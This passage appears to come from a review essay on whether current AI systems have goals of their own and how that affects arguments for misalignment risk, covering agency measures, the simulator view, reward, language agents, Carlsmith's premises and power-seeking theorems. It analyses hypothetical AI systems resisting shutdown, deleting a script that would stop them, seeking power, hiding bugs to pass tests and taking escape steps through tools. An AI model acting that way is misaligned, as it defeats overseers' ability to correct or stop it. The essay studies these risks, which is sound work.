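The best reply to the deeper objection is that attributions of goals are relative but still useful. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every verdict about agency depends on choices such as where to draw the system's boundary and which goals count as meaningful. Without a choice about which goals count, one could say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. They still think a science of agency is possible, as long as researchers state their choices. *The Veto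 Variable* (2026) defends measures like MEG on these grounds, since anyone who uses one has to name the candidate goal.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this approach turns agency into a property of an observer's perspective rather than of the system. This is not a serious problem for the argument for misalignment risk, which depends on predictions about what a system will do rather than on what it wants in some ultimate sense. For example, whether an agent will look for another way in after somebody revokes its password does not depend on who is watching. Observers can also settle some of the questions about the mouse by changing the cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves do not object to using the measures as heuristics, provided that people state the assumptions and use the measures only in appropriate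 settings.

Two possible goals can lead to the same behaviour in every test and to different behaviour afterwards. A system that aims to fix bugs and one that aims to make the tests pass will act the same way until they meet a bug that is easier to hide than to fix. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone knows which goal a system has, though it gives little reason to doubt that the system has one.

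### Four kinds of goal

People who agree that a system has a goal may mean different things by it. Often they mean a goal supplied in a prompt, such as booking a flight to Oslo. Carlsmith allows that a system can be an agentic planner when it has a task and have no objectives otherwise. Bengio and colleagues point out that even a pure text predictor can serve as an agent this way, because a prompt that states a goal leads it to write what a person with that goal would probably write.

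A system that keeps a goal across contexts pursues it whoever the user is and whatever they ask for. For example, a chatbot might steer every conversation toward keeping the user talking. According to Bengio and colleagues, pursuing a goal requires a persistent state that keeps track of it. If the goal outlasts the conversation, that state could be the network's fixed weights or a file of notes that the scaffold loads each time.

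A goal has wide scope if it concerns a long period or a large part of the world. Winning a game of chess is a narrow goal, while raising a company's market share over ten years is a wide one. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must appear at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow as toward next week. Researchers can therefore look for signs of a distant goal without waiting years. But goal-directedness toward tomorrow does not establish a distant goal, because the agent may be indifferent to what happens later.

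Finally, a system may resist correction by acting to stop people from changing or ending its pursuit of a goal. Soares expects this from anything that is good enough at removing obstacles, because a person trying to shut it down is one more obstacle. But a review posted with his essay points out that an AI, like a person, could want both a distant outcome and to act with integrity, and might choose integrity when the two conflict.

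Each kind can occur without the others. A user can give a goal as large as ending malaria to a chatbot that loses it when the conversation ends. A model that has learned in training to flatter people could do so in every conversation without aiming at anything beyond its next reply. An agent given an afternoon's work might delete the script that was about to stop it.

### The model, the character and the scaffolded system

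It is also unclear what "the AI" refers to when people say it has a goal. Abel and colleagues recall the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person using a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. A chatbot or coding agent has at least three plausible boundaries.

The bare model is the trained network on its own. The character is whoever the model portrays in a given context, such as a polite assistant or the villain of a story. The scaffolded system is the model and its scaffold together. One model can portray thousands of characters and be part of thousands of scaffolded systems.

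A system can pursue a goal that the model inside it does not have. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn even a non-agentic question-answering model into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, acting on its answers, and telling it the results. Similarly, Carlsmith allows that an agentic planner could consist of many parts that do not plan.

Replacing one part of an AI system at a time can show where its goal comes from. If the goal disappears when the prompt is edited, the prompt was supplying it. If it persists under new prompts and scaffolds but disappears when the model is replaced, it was probably in the weights. If it moves with the memory file from one model to another, it was in the file. So even if language models have no goals of their own, a product built on one may have them.

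### Five hard cases

The definitions give different verdicts on some awkward examples:

| | Steers past obstacles | Plans using a model of the world | Affordances, preference and intelligence | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely; an open window can defeat it | No | A preference, with almost none of the rest | Top score for keeping the set temperature |
| Chess program | Yes, within the game | Usually, but without strategic awareness | Yes, in a narrow domain | High for winning |
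| Blender that fetches apples | Yes | Depends on how it works | Probably | High, if someone thinks to measure apples |
| Chatbot playing a schemer | Its words alone do not show it | Not if it merely writes out a plan | Few affordances without tools | Uninformative about its text |
| Coding agent that works for hours | Yes, if it recovers from setbacks | Probably | Yes | Possible in principle, for the state of the code |

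MEG does not measure how dangerous a system is. A thermostat that always switches the heating correctly is as predictable as the perfect mouse, so it gets the same top score of 0.69 for each choice between on and off.

The blender is harder to classify because more than one mechanism could produce its behaviour. If it follows a fixed routine that suits one kitchen, it resembles Grace's house-tidier, and moving the pantry would probably make it fail. If it finds the apples wherever they are, it would be hard to deny that it meets Carlsmith's standard of "close enough" to planning, even if it contains no recognizable plan.

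Scheming is hard to identify in a chatbot because its words are also its actions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that researchers can guess at an animal's drives, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating explain much of its behavior, but are uncertain about both the goals and the beliefs of language models. If a chatbot contradicts itself, it may be unclear which statement reflects its beliefs. If a user asks for a story in which an AI plots to escape, the character in the story has a goal, but the prompt supplied it and it ends with the story. If the same chatbot can run commands on a computer and runs the ones the character would type, the system is taking real steps toward escape, even if the model is only playing a part.

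A coding agent leaves more evidence, because its actions can contradict what it says. If it finds that a package is missing, installs it, finds that the program still fails, and tries another approach, it has shown some wanting in Soares's sense. But it is probably pursuing the task in the prompt, and working on that task for several hours does not make it the agent's own goal. Behaviour that the instructions do not explain would be evidence of a further goal, especially if it recurred when different people assigned different tasks.

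### Which sense the risk argument needs

The argument for misalignment risk applies to whatever system acts in the world, usually a model together with its scaffolding, and the goal may come from any part of that system. The system must be an agentic planner with strategic awareness, because it will seek power as a means to its goal only if it can work out that power would help. Attributing a goal to a thermostat helps us predict its behavior, but a goal in that sense is not enough for the argument.

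An AI system can be goal-directed without feelings, malice or a fixed goal. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats goals as something agents can set, reset and revise as their surroundings and abilities change. *The Veto Variable* assumes complete, transitive and continuous preferences, but only so that a single number can represent how well the agent is doing. Carlsmith's version of the argument doesn't require these assumptions.

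The scope of an agent's goal matters more than whether the goal persists across contexts. An agent that only needs to finish a report by five o'clock has little reason to amass money, although it might still have a reason to avoid being switched off at four. An agent could do damage in a single long run even if its goal did not persist, but a goal in the weights would push every copy of the model in the same direction.

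The definition of goal-directedness should not include resistance to correction, because that resistance is part of the conflict over human control predicted in link 4 of the argument. Including it would assume what still has to be shown there.

A goal in a prompt can satisfy link 2, that the systems pursue goals. It can satisfy link 3, that the goals are unintended, only if the system pursues something other than what the user meant. To block the argument at link 2, a critic therefore has to show that the working system, given a long task and real tools, will not plan around obstacles toward outcomes its users never requested. It is not enough to show that a bare model pursues no goals when nobody has asked it to do anything.

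## The claim that current methods produce tools without goals of their own

The main argument for the agency-level claim is about where current systems get their competence. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Current systems become competent mainly by imitating what people have written.
2. Imitation reproduces behaviour without giving a system a drive toward any outcome.
3. Therefore, current systems can become more competent without acquiring goals of their own.

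"Current systems" here means models that have been through both pretraining and post-training, so the argument works only if post-training adds little of their competence. Even then, it doesn't show that today's systems have no goals. For that, a critic would also have to show that nothing else in their training supplies any.

### From observation to behaviour

Byrnes, who proposed the sealed-box experiment, describes the mechanism in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). He asks why an AI would take a skilful step in a plan, since random outputs would almost never add up to a competent one. For an LLM, he says, 99 percent of the explanation is that a person would have written the same thing in similar circumstances. For the more brain-like AI that he expects to replace LLMs, 99 percent of the explanation would be that the step belongs to a plan the AI wants to carry out because of its current and past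 rewards.

When the next letter in a training text is "a", pretraining makes the network more likely to output "a" in that context. This turns an observation directly into a behaviour, which Byrnes calls a "magical transmutation" because nothing similar happens in people. Someone listening to a speech may predict the next word, but to say it they must send commands to their mouth, and the prediction does not contain those commands. People do imitate one another, but only when they want to. You are more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does.

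Byrnes also imagines a person with no social instincts who sees a man stand in a queue and get ice cream a few minutes later. This person learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but will join the queue only if they already want some. A pretrained network continuing a story about the queue may well write that the next person joins it, whether or not anything in the network wants ice cream.

This difference affects how much to trust friendly behaviour. When a person is kind, we are usually right to assume that the kindness isn't part of a ruthless scheme. Byrnes thinks we can assume the same of an LLM that learned kindness by imitating people, at least if it has had little RL on verifiable rewards.

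Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, often compares an LLM to an actress behind a mask who works out what a character would say and then decides to say it. Byrnes replies that this comparison relies on a feature of human minds, which separate expecting something from deciding what to do about it. In a pretrained network, the prediction is the output, so there is no later step at which an actress could decide anything. This is a good reply about the training procedure, but it is less conclusive about what a very large network might have learned to do internally to predict well.

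### How much each stage contributes

Byrnes explains his figure of 99 percent with a "somewhat-made-up example" in which a prompt asks for a difficult mathematical proof. He guesses the chance of a correct answer after each stage of training. In the table, one order of magnitude is a tenfold increase in that chance.

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Increase | Orders of magnitude | Share of the total |
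|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | $10^{-50}$ | | | |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | $10^{47}$-fold | 47 | 95% |
| Training on preferences | 1% | 10-fold | 1 | 2% |
| RL on verifiable rewards | 30% | 30-fold | 1.5 | 3% |

The total is

$$\log_{10}\frac{0.3}{10^{-50}}\approx 49.5$$

so pretraining supplies about 95 percent of the improvement, a little less than the 99 percent that Byrnes claims.

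That share depends heavily on the starting figure. An untrained network that picks at random from 50,000 possible tokens has roughly a $10^{-50}$ chance of producing one particular string of ten or eleven tokens, which would be a very short proof. If only one wording of a 500-token proof counted as correct, the starting chance would be about $10^{-2350}$, and pretraining's share would rise to 99.9 percent. But much of the increase would come from learning to write grammatical sentences and standard notation. The length of the answer can therefore change the percentage even when the mathematical skill came from the same place.

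If the guesses are roughly right, the example suggests that post-training mostly makes some patterns the network learned in pretraining more likely and creates few new ones. Byrnes adds that training on preferences uses far less compute than pretraining and often includes a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. RL on verifiable rewards uses more compute, but he thinks most of it goes into generating attempts, with relatively few changes to the weights.

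RL on verifiable rewards still matters in this example. It accounts for 29 of the 30 percentage points in the final success rate and cuts the average number of attempts needed to get a correct proof from 100 to about three. The difference is even greater for long tasks. If a job had ten independent steps, each as hard as this proof, the model would finish it once in $10^{20}$ attempts before RL and once in about 170,000 attempts afterwards.

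The example also does not show that post-training cannot give a model goals. The two later stages together make the correct proof 300 times as likely, which is enough to turn a pattern that appears once in 300 answers into one that appears almost every time. If pretraining has taught the network to imitate many characters, a few of them ruthless, post-training would need only a small share of the total improvement to make a ruthless character the usual one. Whether it does so depends on what post-training rewards, which these percentages do not measure.

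All the numbers are guesses. For the last stage, Byrnes cites a paper that measured how much RL adds to a base model, but he is not sure how far to trust it. He also warns that LLMs may generalize in ways that people would not, as when an early Microsoft chatbot made death threats. He further warns that the training data contains plenty of fiction and raw data as well as ordinary human behaviour.

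### A simulator of characters

A related view treats an LLM as a simulator that can produce many characters without being any of them. *Role-play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) uses this view to describe chatbots in everyday psychological terms without crediting them with human characteristics they lack. The simulator is the base model running in a loop that picks each next token and adds it to the text. The characters, called simulacra, exist only while it runs. A user who coaxes a chatbot into making threats has brought out a character who makes threats, not the chatbot's true self. Shanahan and colleagues write that the simulator has no agency of its own, "not even in a degraded sense".

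The laws of physics govern both a fox and the rabbit it is chasing, and favour neither. Similarly, a network that has learned to continue records of chess games has to produce good moves for both White and Black, so it would make little sense to say that the network wants White to win.

The strongest support for this view is that pretraining does not reward a network for its effects on the world. The network only assigns probabilities to tokens that somebody has already written, and its predictions do not affect which tokens come next. A network that cared about predicting text accurately might steer people toward writing predictable text, or resist being switched off so that it could go on predicting, but pretraining gives no advantage to a network that cares about such effects. This does not rule out such a network arising by accident, but nothing in the procedure favors one.

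*Aligning Agents, Tools, and Simulators* (2025) compares the risks of treating LLMs as each of the three. It concludes that agents have a high potential for misalignment and simulators carry a mild to moderate risk, while tools "push the dangers elsewhere", presumably onto whoever uses them. It warns that a mixture of the three is harder to judge. Most products of 2026 are mixtures, since developers train a simulator further and then place it in a scaffold.

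### What reward does to a network

The simulator view starts from a base model, which has had no RL. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner considers what RL does to a network and argues against the common assumption that a system trained with rewards will seek reward for its own sake. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. A person like this would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure.

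Turner argues that reward is better understood as something that changes a network than as something the network seeks. For example, a trainer might press a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can.

1. When the button is pressed, the robot's network is processing the trash, the can and the movement of its own arm.
2. The training algorithm strengthens whatever computations led to the reward, so it strengthens those.
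3. It doesn't strengthen any thoughts about the button, because the robot was not having any.
4. If the robot later finds out what the button does, it already cares about trash, and it will see that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that cares about pressing buttons.

An obvious objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for descendants without producing people who mainly want them. Selection for reward also selects for whatever correlates with reward. For example, if an agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that seek red things as much as agents that seek the goal.

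Turner limits his argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly toward actions that earned reward, without learning a model of how the world responds. He also says he has not analysed RL on pretrained language models, which is how developers now build most leading systems. The trash robot starts with no idea what a reward is, but a pretrained model has been trained on text about rewards, graders and tests before its first RL step, so it could have thoughts about them for RL to strengthen.

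Even if Turner is right, his argument gives little support to the agency-level claim, because the robot in his example does have a goal. It steers toward a future in which somebody has put the trash away, and it declines to press the button because that would get in the way. In a footnote, he quotes his colleague Quintin Pope's remark that such an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it would not endorse. So Turner gives a reason to doubt that systems trained by RL will seek reward, but he still expects them to pursue goals.

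### How much goal-directedness users want

Grace offers a more limited defence. She allows that useful systems may have goals, but argues that they may not need very strong ones. The far end of her spectrum is a utility maximizer, which always does whatever best serves one fixed ranking of outcomes. No physical system, including a person, can fully do this, because the calculations are intractable. Her reflex-driven house-tidier is a "weak pseudo-agent", which makes some outcome more likely without looking for new ways to achieve it or making itself more consistent in pursuing it. She argues that a system can tend to bring something about without being willing to take every effective opportunity to do so.

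Grace's argument about which systems companies will build is economic. If a system has no goal-directedness, a person has to work out what the objective requires and ask for each piece of work. Customers will pay for some goal-directedness to avoid that planning. But they can rarely state exactly what they want, and a system that pushes very hard toward a slightly wrong objective will do expensive damage. Grace notes that employers would often rather have staff who predictably follow the rules than staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. She expects the most profitable level of goal-directedness to be well short of the maximum, though probably higher than would be best for society, because some of the harm falls on other people.

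Grace also doubts that a weakly goal-directed system would inevitably make itself more consistent. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that its preferences are circular and tries to fix this by valuing oranges and pears equally, but its preferences are still circular. Grace admits that such failed repairs may be less common than successful ones.

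Her argument is good evidence that usefulness doesn't require a utility maximizer. It is weaker evidence that the systems people want will be harmless, since nobody knows how much goal-directedness it would take to cause a disaster. Demand has also shifted since she wrote in 2022. Developers such as Xiaomi now pay for RL on long coding and office tasks. A set of reflexes would do badly at these tasks, because an agent has to find another approach when one fails.

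### Agents whose goals people can read

In a 2023 contest essay, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini defend a claim that is easy to mistake for the agency-level claim. They think that some systems built on LLMs, which they call language agents, do have goals, but that these goals are safer than most because people can read them. A language agent's scaffold stores the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations as ordinary sentences in text files.

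Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town populated by such agents. Each agent starts with a written backstory and adds its experiences to a running record. The LLM picks out the important memories from this record and writes a plan for the next day, which is saved in a file that people can read. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up intending to run in a local election and spent the day asking his neighbours to vote for him.

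Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this design avoids several ways training goes wrong. Researchers once rewarded a robot arm for the height of the bottom of a red Lego brick, hoping it would stack the brick on a blue one, but the arm learned to flip the red brick over. You can tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one, and its LLM has enough common sense not to flip it over instead. Similarly, systems that learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys they didn't need, whereas a language agent can work out that spare keys are useless.

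They estimate that the rise of language agents should cut the chance of a misalignment catastrophe, if developers build artificial general intelligence, about tenfold. They start from the last four of Carlsmith's six premises and work through two illustrations:

| Premise, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith's estimate | With large cuts | With modest cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that avoid seeking power are much harder to build | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
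| Some systems meet conditions that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **All four** | **about 10%** | **about 0.05%** | **about 1.9%** |

The large cuts reduce the total 200-fold and the modest cuts about fivefold, so the headline tenfold reduction lies between two illustrations that differ by a factor of nearly 40. The result is only as reliable as the judgments about how far to cut each estimate. It also depends on companies continuing to build systems this way, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected, partly because customers like systems they can understand.

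The estimate would also be too optimistic if the LLM had goals that did not appear in the files. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider an imaginary GPT-10 that is supposed to plan a Valentine's Day party but secretly promotes its own ends. They answer that the LLM would not know how to steer an agent, because nobody tells it that its outputs are driving one, and that it would have to write any long-term scheme into a memory that people can read, because its weights stay fixed while it works. This was a reasonable description of many agents in 2023, but it is a poor description of a model that has gone through agentic RL, in which the model learns by acting through tools and seeing what happens. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini did foresee one pressure in this direction. They wrote that companies would have a reason to invest more in RL if language agents performed worse than RL agents.

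They therefore dispute a different link in the argument for misalignment risk. They accept link 2, that the systems pursue goals, but argue that link 3, that the goals are unintended, is much less likely than it seems. Someone could agree with them entirely and still reject the agency-level claim.

### Copying people may copy their goals

The premise that imitation reproduces behaviour without a drive toward outcomes is hard to defend as stated. People often write to achieve a goal, such as a better price or a working program. A network has to keep track of the writer's goal to predict this writing well, and if it continues the text, it will continue to pursue that goal.

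Byrnes accepts this. He writes that human-like desires, habits and beliefs come along with the behaviour because they produce it in people. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), a commentary co-written by Peter Salib, also argues that systems that learn mainly by imitation should end up with goals like those of the people they imitate, and that LLMs seem to have vaguely human-like goals. Neither account supports the view that LLMs have no goals, though both are reassuring about which goals they are likely to have.

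Human-like goals may not be safe either. People compete for scarce resources, with results ranging from petty crime to world wars. Salib and his co-author think that even fairly well-aligned, human-like AI could compete with humanity in the same way.

A defender of the agency-level claim can reply that the desires belong to the character and not the model. This reply works well for a base model, which will continue a miser's diary as readily as a philanthropist's. It is weaker for a finished chatbot, because developers use post-training to make the model play one character in nearly every conversation. If that character wants something, the desire is in the weights, so every copy of the model has it.

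### A tool can be part of an agent

The imitation argument applies to the model, but people usually deploy a model inside a scaffold. The LLM behind Smallville also wrote plans for residents who were not running for office, and there is no reason to think it wanted Sam Moore to win. Yet the system that combined the LLM with Moore's file campaigned for him all day.

Shanahan and colleagues concede that when a chatbot can act through email or other tools, the distinction between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot".

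A critic could answer that a person still supplies the goal in such cases, by writing Sam's backstory or typing in the request. That is true, but the LLM fills in most of the steps toward the goal, drawing on what a character with that goal would probably do. If someone asks an agent to win an election for them, it may come up with tactics that they would have forbidden if they had thought of them.

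### The claim may describe only models with little RL

All of these arguments are strongest for models that have had little RL, because RL on verifiable rewards rewards a network for results. Byrnes says that many of his reasons for feeling good about LLMs apply less than they used to, and that more RL erodes the safety that imitation provides. Salib and his co-author warn that reasoning models, which are trained with this kind of RL, are not pure imitators. They compare this RL to the training of AlphaZero, a board-game program that learned without human examples and uses strategies that people sometimes find incomprehensible.

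RL does not erase what a network learned in pretraining, so a model can be shaped partly by imitation and partly by selection for results. The claim that it has no goals needs a separate argument for each part. To extend the agency-level claim to the agents of late 2026, a critic would need a reason to think that selecting a network for its results also leaves it without goals. Turner's essay does not supply one, because the robot he describes has a goal, which is to put the trash away.

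## Why the claim about goals bears more directly on misalignment risk

The argument for misalignment risk concerns systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. If the agency-level claim is right, systems built with current methods pursue no goals, so the argument does not apply to them, however capable they become. The capability-level claim is only that these methods will not produce systems capable enough for the argument to matter. Developers may reach that level with other methods, and the argument would then apply to those systems.

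### What counts as misaligned

Carlsmith illustrates the narrow sense of misalignment with a system built to make money on the stock market. If it buys a share that then falls, its behaviour was unintended but not misaligned, because its forecast was at fault, not its objective. Misaligned behaviour usually looks competent. Carlsmith compares it to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation.

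Limiting misalignment risk to systems with goals is more than a matter of definition, because goals affect what happens after something goes wrong. A machine without goals can still cause a disaster, and Carlsmith allows that one could discuss catastrophic behaviour of any origin instead of alignment. But a system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't resist losing that power when people step in, so they have a good chance of containing the problem before it threatens everyone. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. Computer viruses and pathogens are an intermediate case, because they spread and persist without planning anything.

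The usual case for expecting a conflict rests on instrumental convergence and the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bales and colleagues point out that both theses assume AI systems will have goals, and they think this assumption may deserve more scrutiny. They cite Eric Drexler, who argues that building advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense is both possible and desirable. If Drexler is right, neither thesis applies to the systems he has in mind.

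### The premises one by one

Carlsmith's six premises show where each claim has its effect. His estimates are for 2070, and each takes the earlier premises as given.

| Premise | Estimate | If current methods give no goals | If current methods fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build capable, planning, strategically aware systems | 65% | Current methods cannot supply the planning | Current methods cannot supply the ability; others might |
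| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Weaker, if goal-free systems do the same work | Unchanged |
| 3. Versions that avoid seeking power are much harder to build | 40% | Does not arise for goal-free systems | Unchanged for later systems |
| 4. Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Does not arise | Unchanged for later systems |
| 5. This ends in the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% | Does not arise | Unchanged for later systems |
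| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Does not arise | Unchanged for later systems |

The entry for premise 2 depends on an unusual sense of "incentives". Carlsmith says that if people want tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though nobody wants a fire. Similarly, premise 2 could be true because planning systems are the cheapest way to get some useful result. He gives the premise a 20 percent chance of being false, mainly because planning and strategic awareness might turn out not to be very useful, even for tasks that seem to require them. He is wary of his intuitions here because people have often been wrong about which human abilities a machine will need for a task.

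Premises 3 to 6 concern what systems with objectives will do. The capability-level claim has no bearing on whether those premises are true, and at most postpones when they matter.

### A worked example

A simplified version of the argument has three factors:

$$\text{risk}=C\times A\times R$$

$C$ is the chance that highly capable systems exist by a given date, $A$ is the chance that they are goal-directed, and $R$ is the chance of catastrophe if they are both. Carlsmith's first estimate can stand in for $C$ and his second for $A$. The other four give

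$$R=0.40\times0.65\times0.40\times0.95\approx0.099$$

and the whole product is $0.65\times0.8\times0.099$, or about 5 percent. Now suppose that a critic persuades someone to cut either $C$ or $A$ to 0.2.

| | $C$ | $A$ | Risk by 2070 | Risk if capable systems exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from Carlsmith | 0.65 | 0.8 | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| Capability critic persuades | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6% | 7.9% |
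| Agency critic persuades | 0.65 | 0.2 | 1.3% | 2.0% |

The two cuts bring the total to about the same level. The gap between 1.6 and 1.3 percent arises because going from 0.8 to 0.2 is a larger proportional cut than going from 0.65 to 0.2. It is too small to be meaningful, since Carlsmith reports that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

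The last column shows the difference between the claims. If capable systems arrive in 2045 after all, someone who had relied on a low $C$ faces a risk of 7.9 percent, the same as someone who had never heard the capability-level claim, while someone who had relied on a low $A$ faces 2 percent. The same happens if the date moves. If the chance of capable systems reaches 0.9 by some later year, the risk is 7.1 percent with $A$ at 0.8 and 1.8 percent with $A$ at 0.2.

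These numbers are only illustrative, because Carlsmith did not divide the problem this way. His first premise already includes agentic planning, so 65 percent is probably too low for capability alone. A strong incentive to build goal-directed systems does not guarantee that they will exist. The division is also somewhat arbitrary, since in an appendix he drops the premise about incentives, uses three premises instead of six, and still gets about 5 percent. Finally, the example holds $A$ fixed while $C$ changes, although goal-directedness may well rise with competence.

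Even if $A$ were zero, Carlsmith's estimate would not be zero, because he would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not fit his premises. One of his examples is a system that seeks power without meeting his definition of a planning, strategically aware system.

### Weak systems cannot overpower anyone

Proof that no AI system will ever be dangerous would rule out misalignment risk as completely as proof that none will ever have a goal, because a product is zero whenever any factor is zero. Defenders of the capability-level claim can fairly point this out, but neither LeCun nor Byrnes offers such a proof, and both expect machines to surpass people eventually by some other route. Their arguments are reasons to think current methods are less likely to get there, which lowers $C$ only to the extent that nobody finds a replacement in time.

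AI may also need less ability to be dangerous than these critics assume. Bales and colleagues describe three ways in which AI systems could acquire enough power to be dangerous, and only one of them requires systems far more capable than the smartest humans. Software is easy to copy, so a large population of moderately capable systems could also become powerful if they cooperated. Or people might hand power to AI, for instance when a military lets it control drones. In *Slopworld 2035*, a scenario posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, AI that is dumber than people destroys humanity through hype, overconfidence and greed.

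Byrnes (2023) acknowledges this gap in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*. He did not think LLMs, given their shortcomings, would be powerful enough to overthrow humanity, but he wasn't confident enough to argue against preparing for it. In a note added in June 2026, he withdrew the word "plateau" because an AI can keep getting better at some things while remaining bad at others. He gives the example of chess engines, which improve with every release but which nobody expects to take over the world.

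That comparison helps the capability critic only if a takeover would need the missing abilities. The objection is strong if AI falls short in every skill that brings power. A shortfall in housework gives it little support, because Carlsmith's standard for advanced capability does not include housework.

### Harm from systems without goals

Competent AI tools without goals could still lead to very bad outcomes, because people could misuse them. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe a dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that does every kind of intellectual work much better than people. Misaligned AGI may take over, while aligned AGI will pursue the ends of whoever controls it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it plausible that no human can be trusted with that much power. A small group could use aligned AGI to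 seize control covertly, or to manipulate a population into accepting them as leaders.

They assume throughout that AGI pursues goals, so their argument does not directly cover a tool without goals, but it extends easily to one. They observe that a would-be dictator cannot use a badly misaligned system, because it will not reliably carry out the plan. A goal-free system that does expert work on request does not have this drawback. So if the agency-level claim is true and the capability-level claim is false, AI may be rather well suited to misuse.

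Carlsmith's estimates leave out catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, so $R$ does not include them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that capable systems bring a further 5 percent chance of a misuse catastrophe whether or not they have goals. The total risk is then roughly

$$C\times(A\times R+0.05)$$

This comes to 8.4 percent with the starting values. Cutting $C$ to 0.2 lowers it to 2.6 percent, while cutting $A$ to 0.2 lowers it only to 4.5 percent. On these figures, the capability-level claim is more reassuring about AI as a whole, because weak systems are less useful to everyone, including criminals and tyrants.

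Accidents work in much the same way. Bales and colleagues mention pedestrians killed by self-driving cars, and people can explain those deaths and want to prevent them without attributing a goal to the car. The agency-level claim responds more directly to fears of misalignment, and someone who mainly fears misuse has little reason to care about it.

### Goals without a grab for power

Another objection is that AI systems will have goals but little follows from this. It concerns $R$, and Thorstad presses it hardest, asking for evidence that agents would seek power to the point of disempowering humanity.

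One common argument is that faulty training could give a system the wrong goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours so that it can test millions of drugs at once. Thorstad replies that such a system would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value some other goal so highly that enough of it could outweigh everything else. When he put Russell's case to GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, it refused, citing unnecessary harm. He adds that the familiar examples of systems learning the wrong goal mostly involve very simple systems, and that none shows an error nearly as large as the argument requires.

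The exchange with GPT-4o is weak evidence. It shows that the model can tell what people would find monstrous, but an agent can know that something is wrong and do it anyway. Thorstad's earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), separates moral understanding from moral motivation, and says that people who predict catastrophe must argue that the motivation will be missing, not just assume it. That is fair, but a developer who wants to rely on the motivation also needs a reason to believe it is there.

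Other writers have tried to prove mathematically that agents will seek power. The best-known result comes from Alex Turner, of the trash-robot example, and several colleagues, in 2021. A stripped-down version conveys the idea. An agent must choose between permanent shutdown and a room containing $n$ states, and it can stay in any state of the room for as long as it likes. It cares about the distant future almost as much as the present, so it heads for whichever state has the highest reward. If the rewards are all different and somebody shuffles them at random among the $n+1$ states, then

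$$P(\text{the agent prefers shutdown})=\frac{1}{n+1}$$

With two states in the room, the agent prefers shutdown in a third of the cases, and with 99 states, in one case out of 100. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that keeping more options open is the better choice under most reassignments of the rewards. Since shutdown leaves no options, most of these agents would avoid it.

Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on shuffled versions of them. If it values being shut down at 3 and nothing else above 2, it will accept shutdown, even if most shuffles would have made it resist. The number of shuffles that lead to resistance would be informative if developers picked rewards at random, but they try to pick good ones. They may fail, but then the argument for risk depends on the difficulty of choosing good rewards, which the theorem does not address.

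He also offers a counterexample, replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a closed network of $m$ harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep. By the same counting argument, the agent prefers Dreamland to a room of $n$ states with probability $m/(m+n)$, so it would choose a Dreamland of 98 states over a room of two states 98 percent of the time. Perhaps most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case there is an easy way to make them harmless. Or perhaps a clever agent would see that the Dreamland states are much alike and treat them as a kind of shutdown, in which case counting states doesn't reliably predict what it would do.

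Even without these problems, the theorem is about avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, which falls far short of conquering the world. "Power" in the proof means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want that to save whales, for example. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

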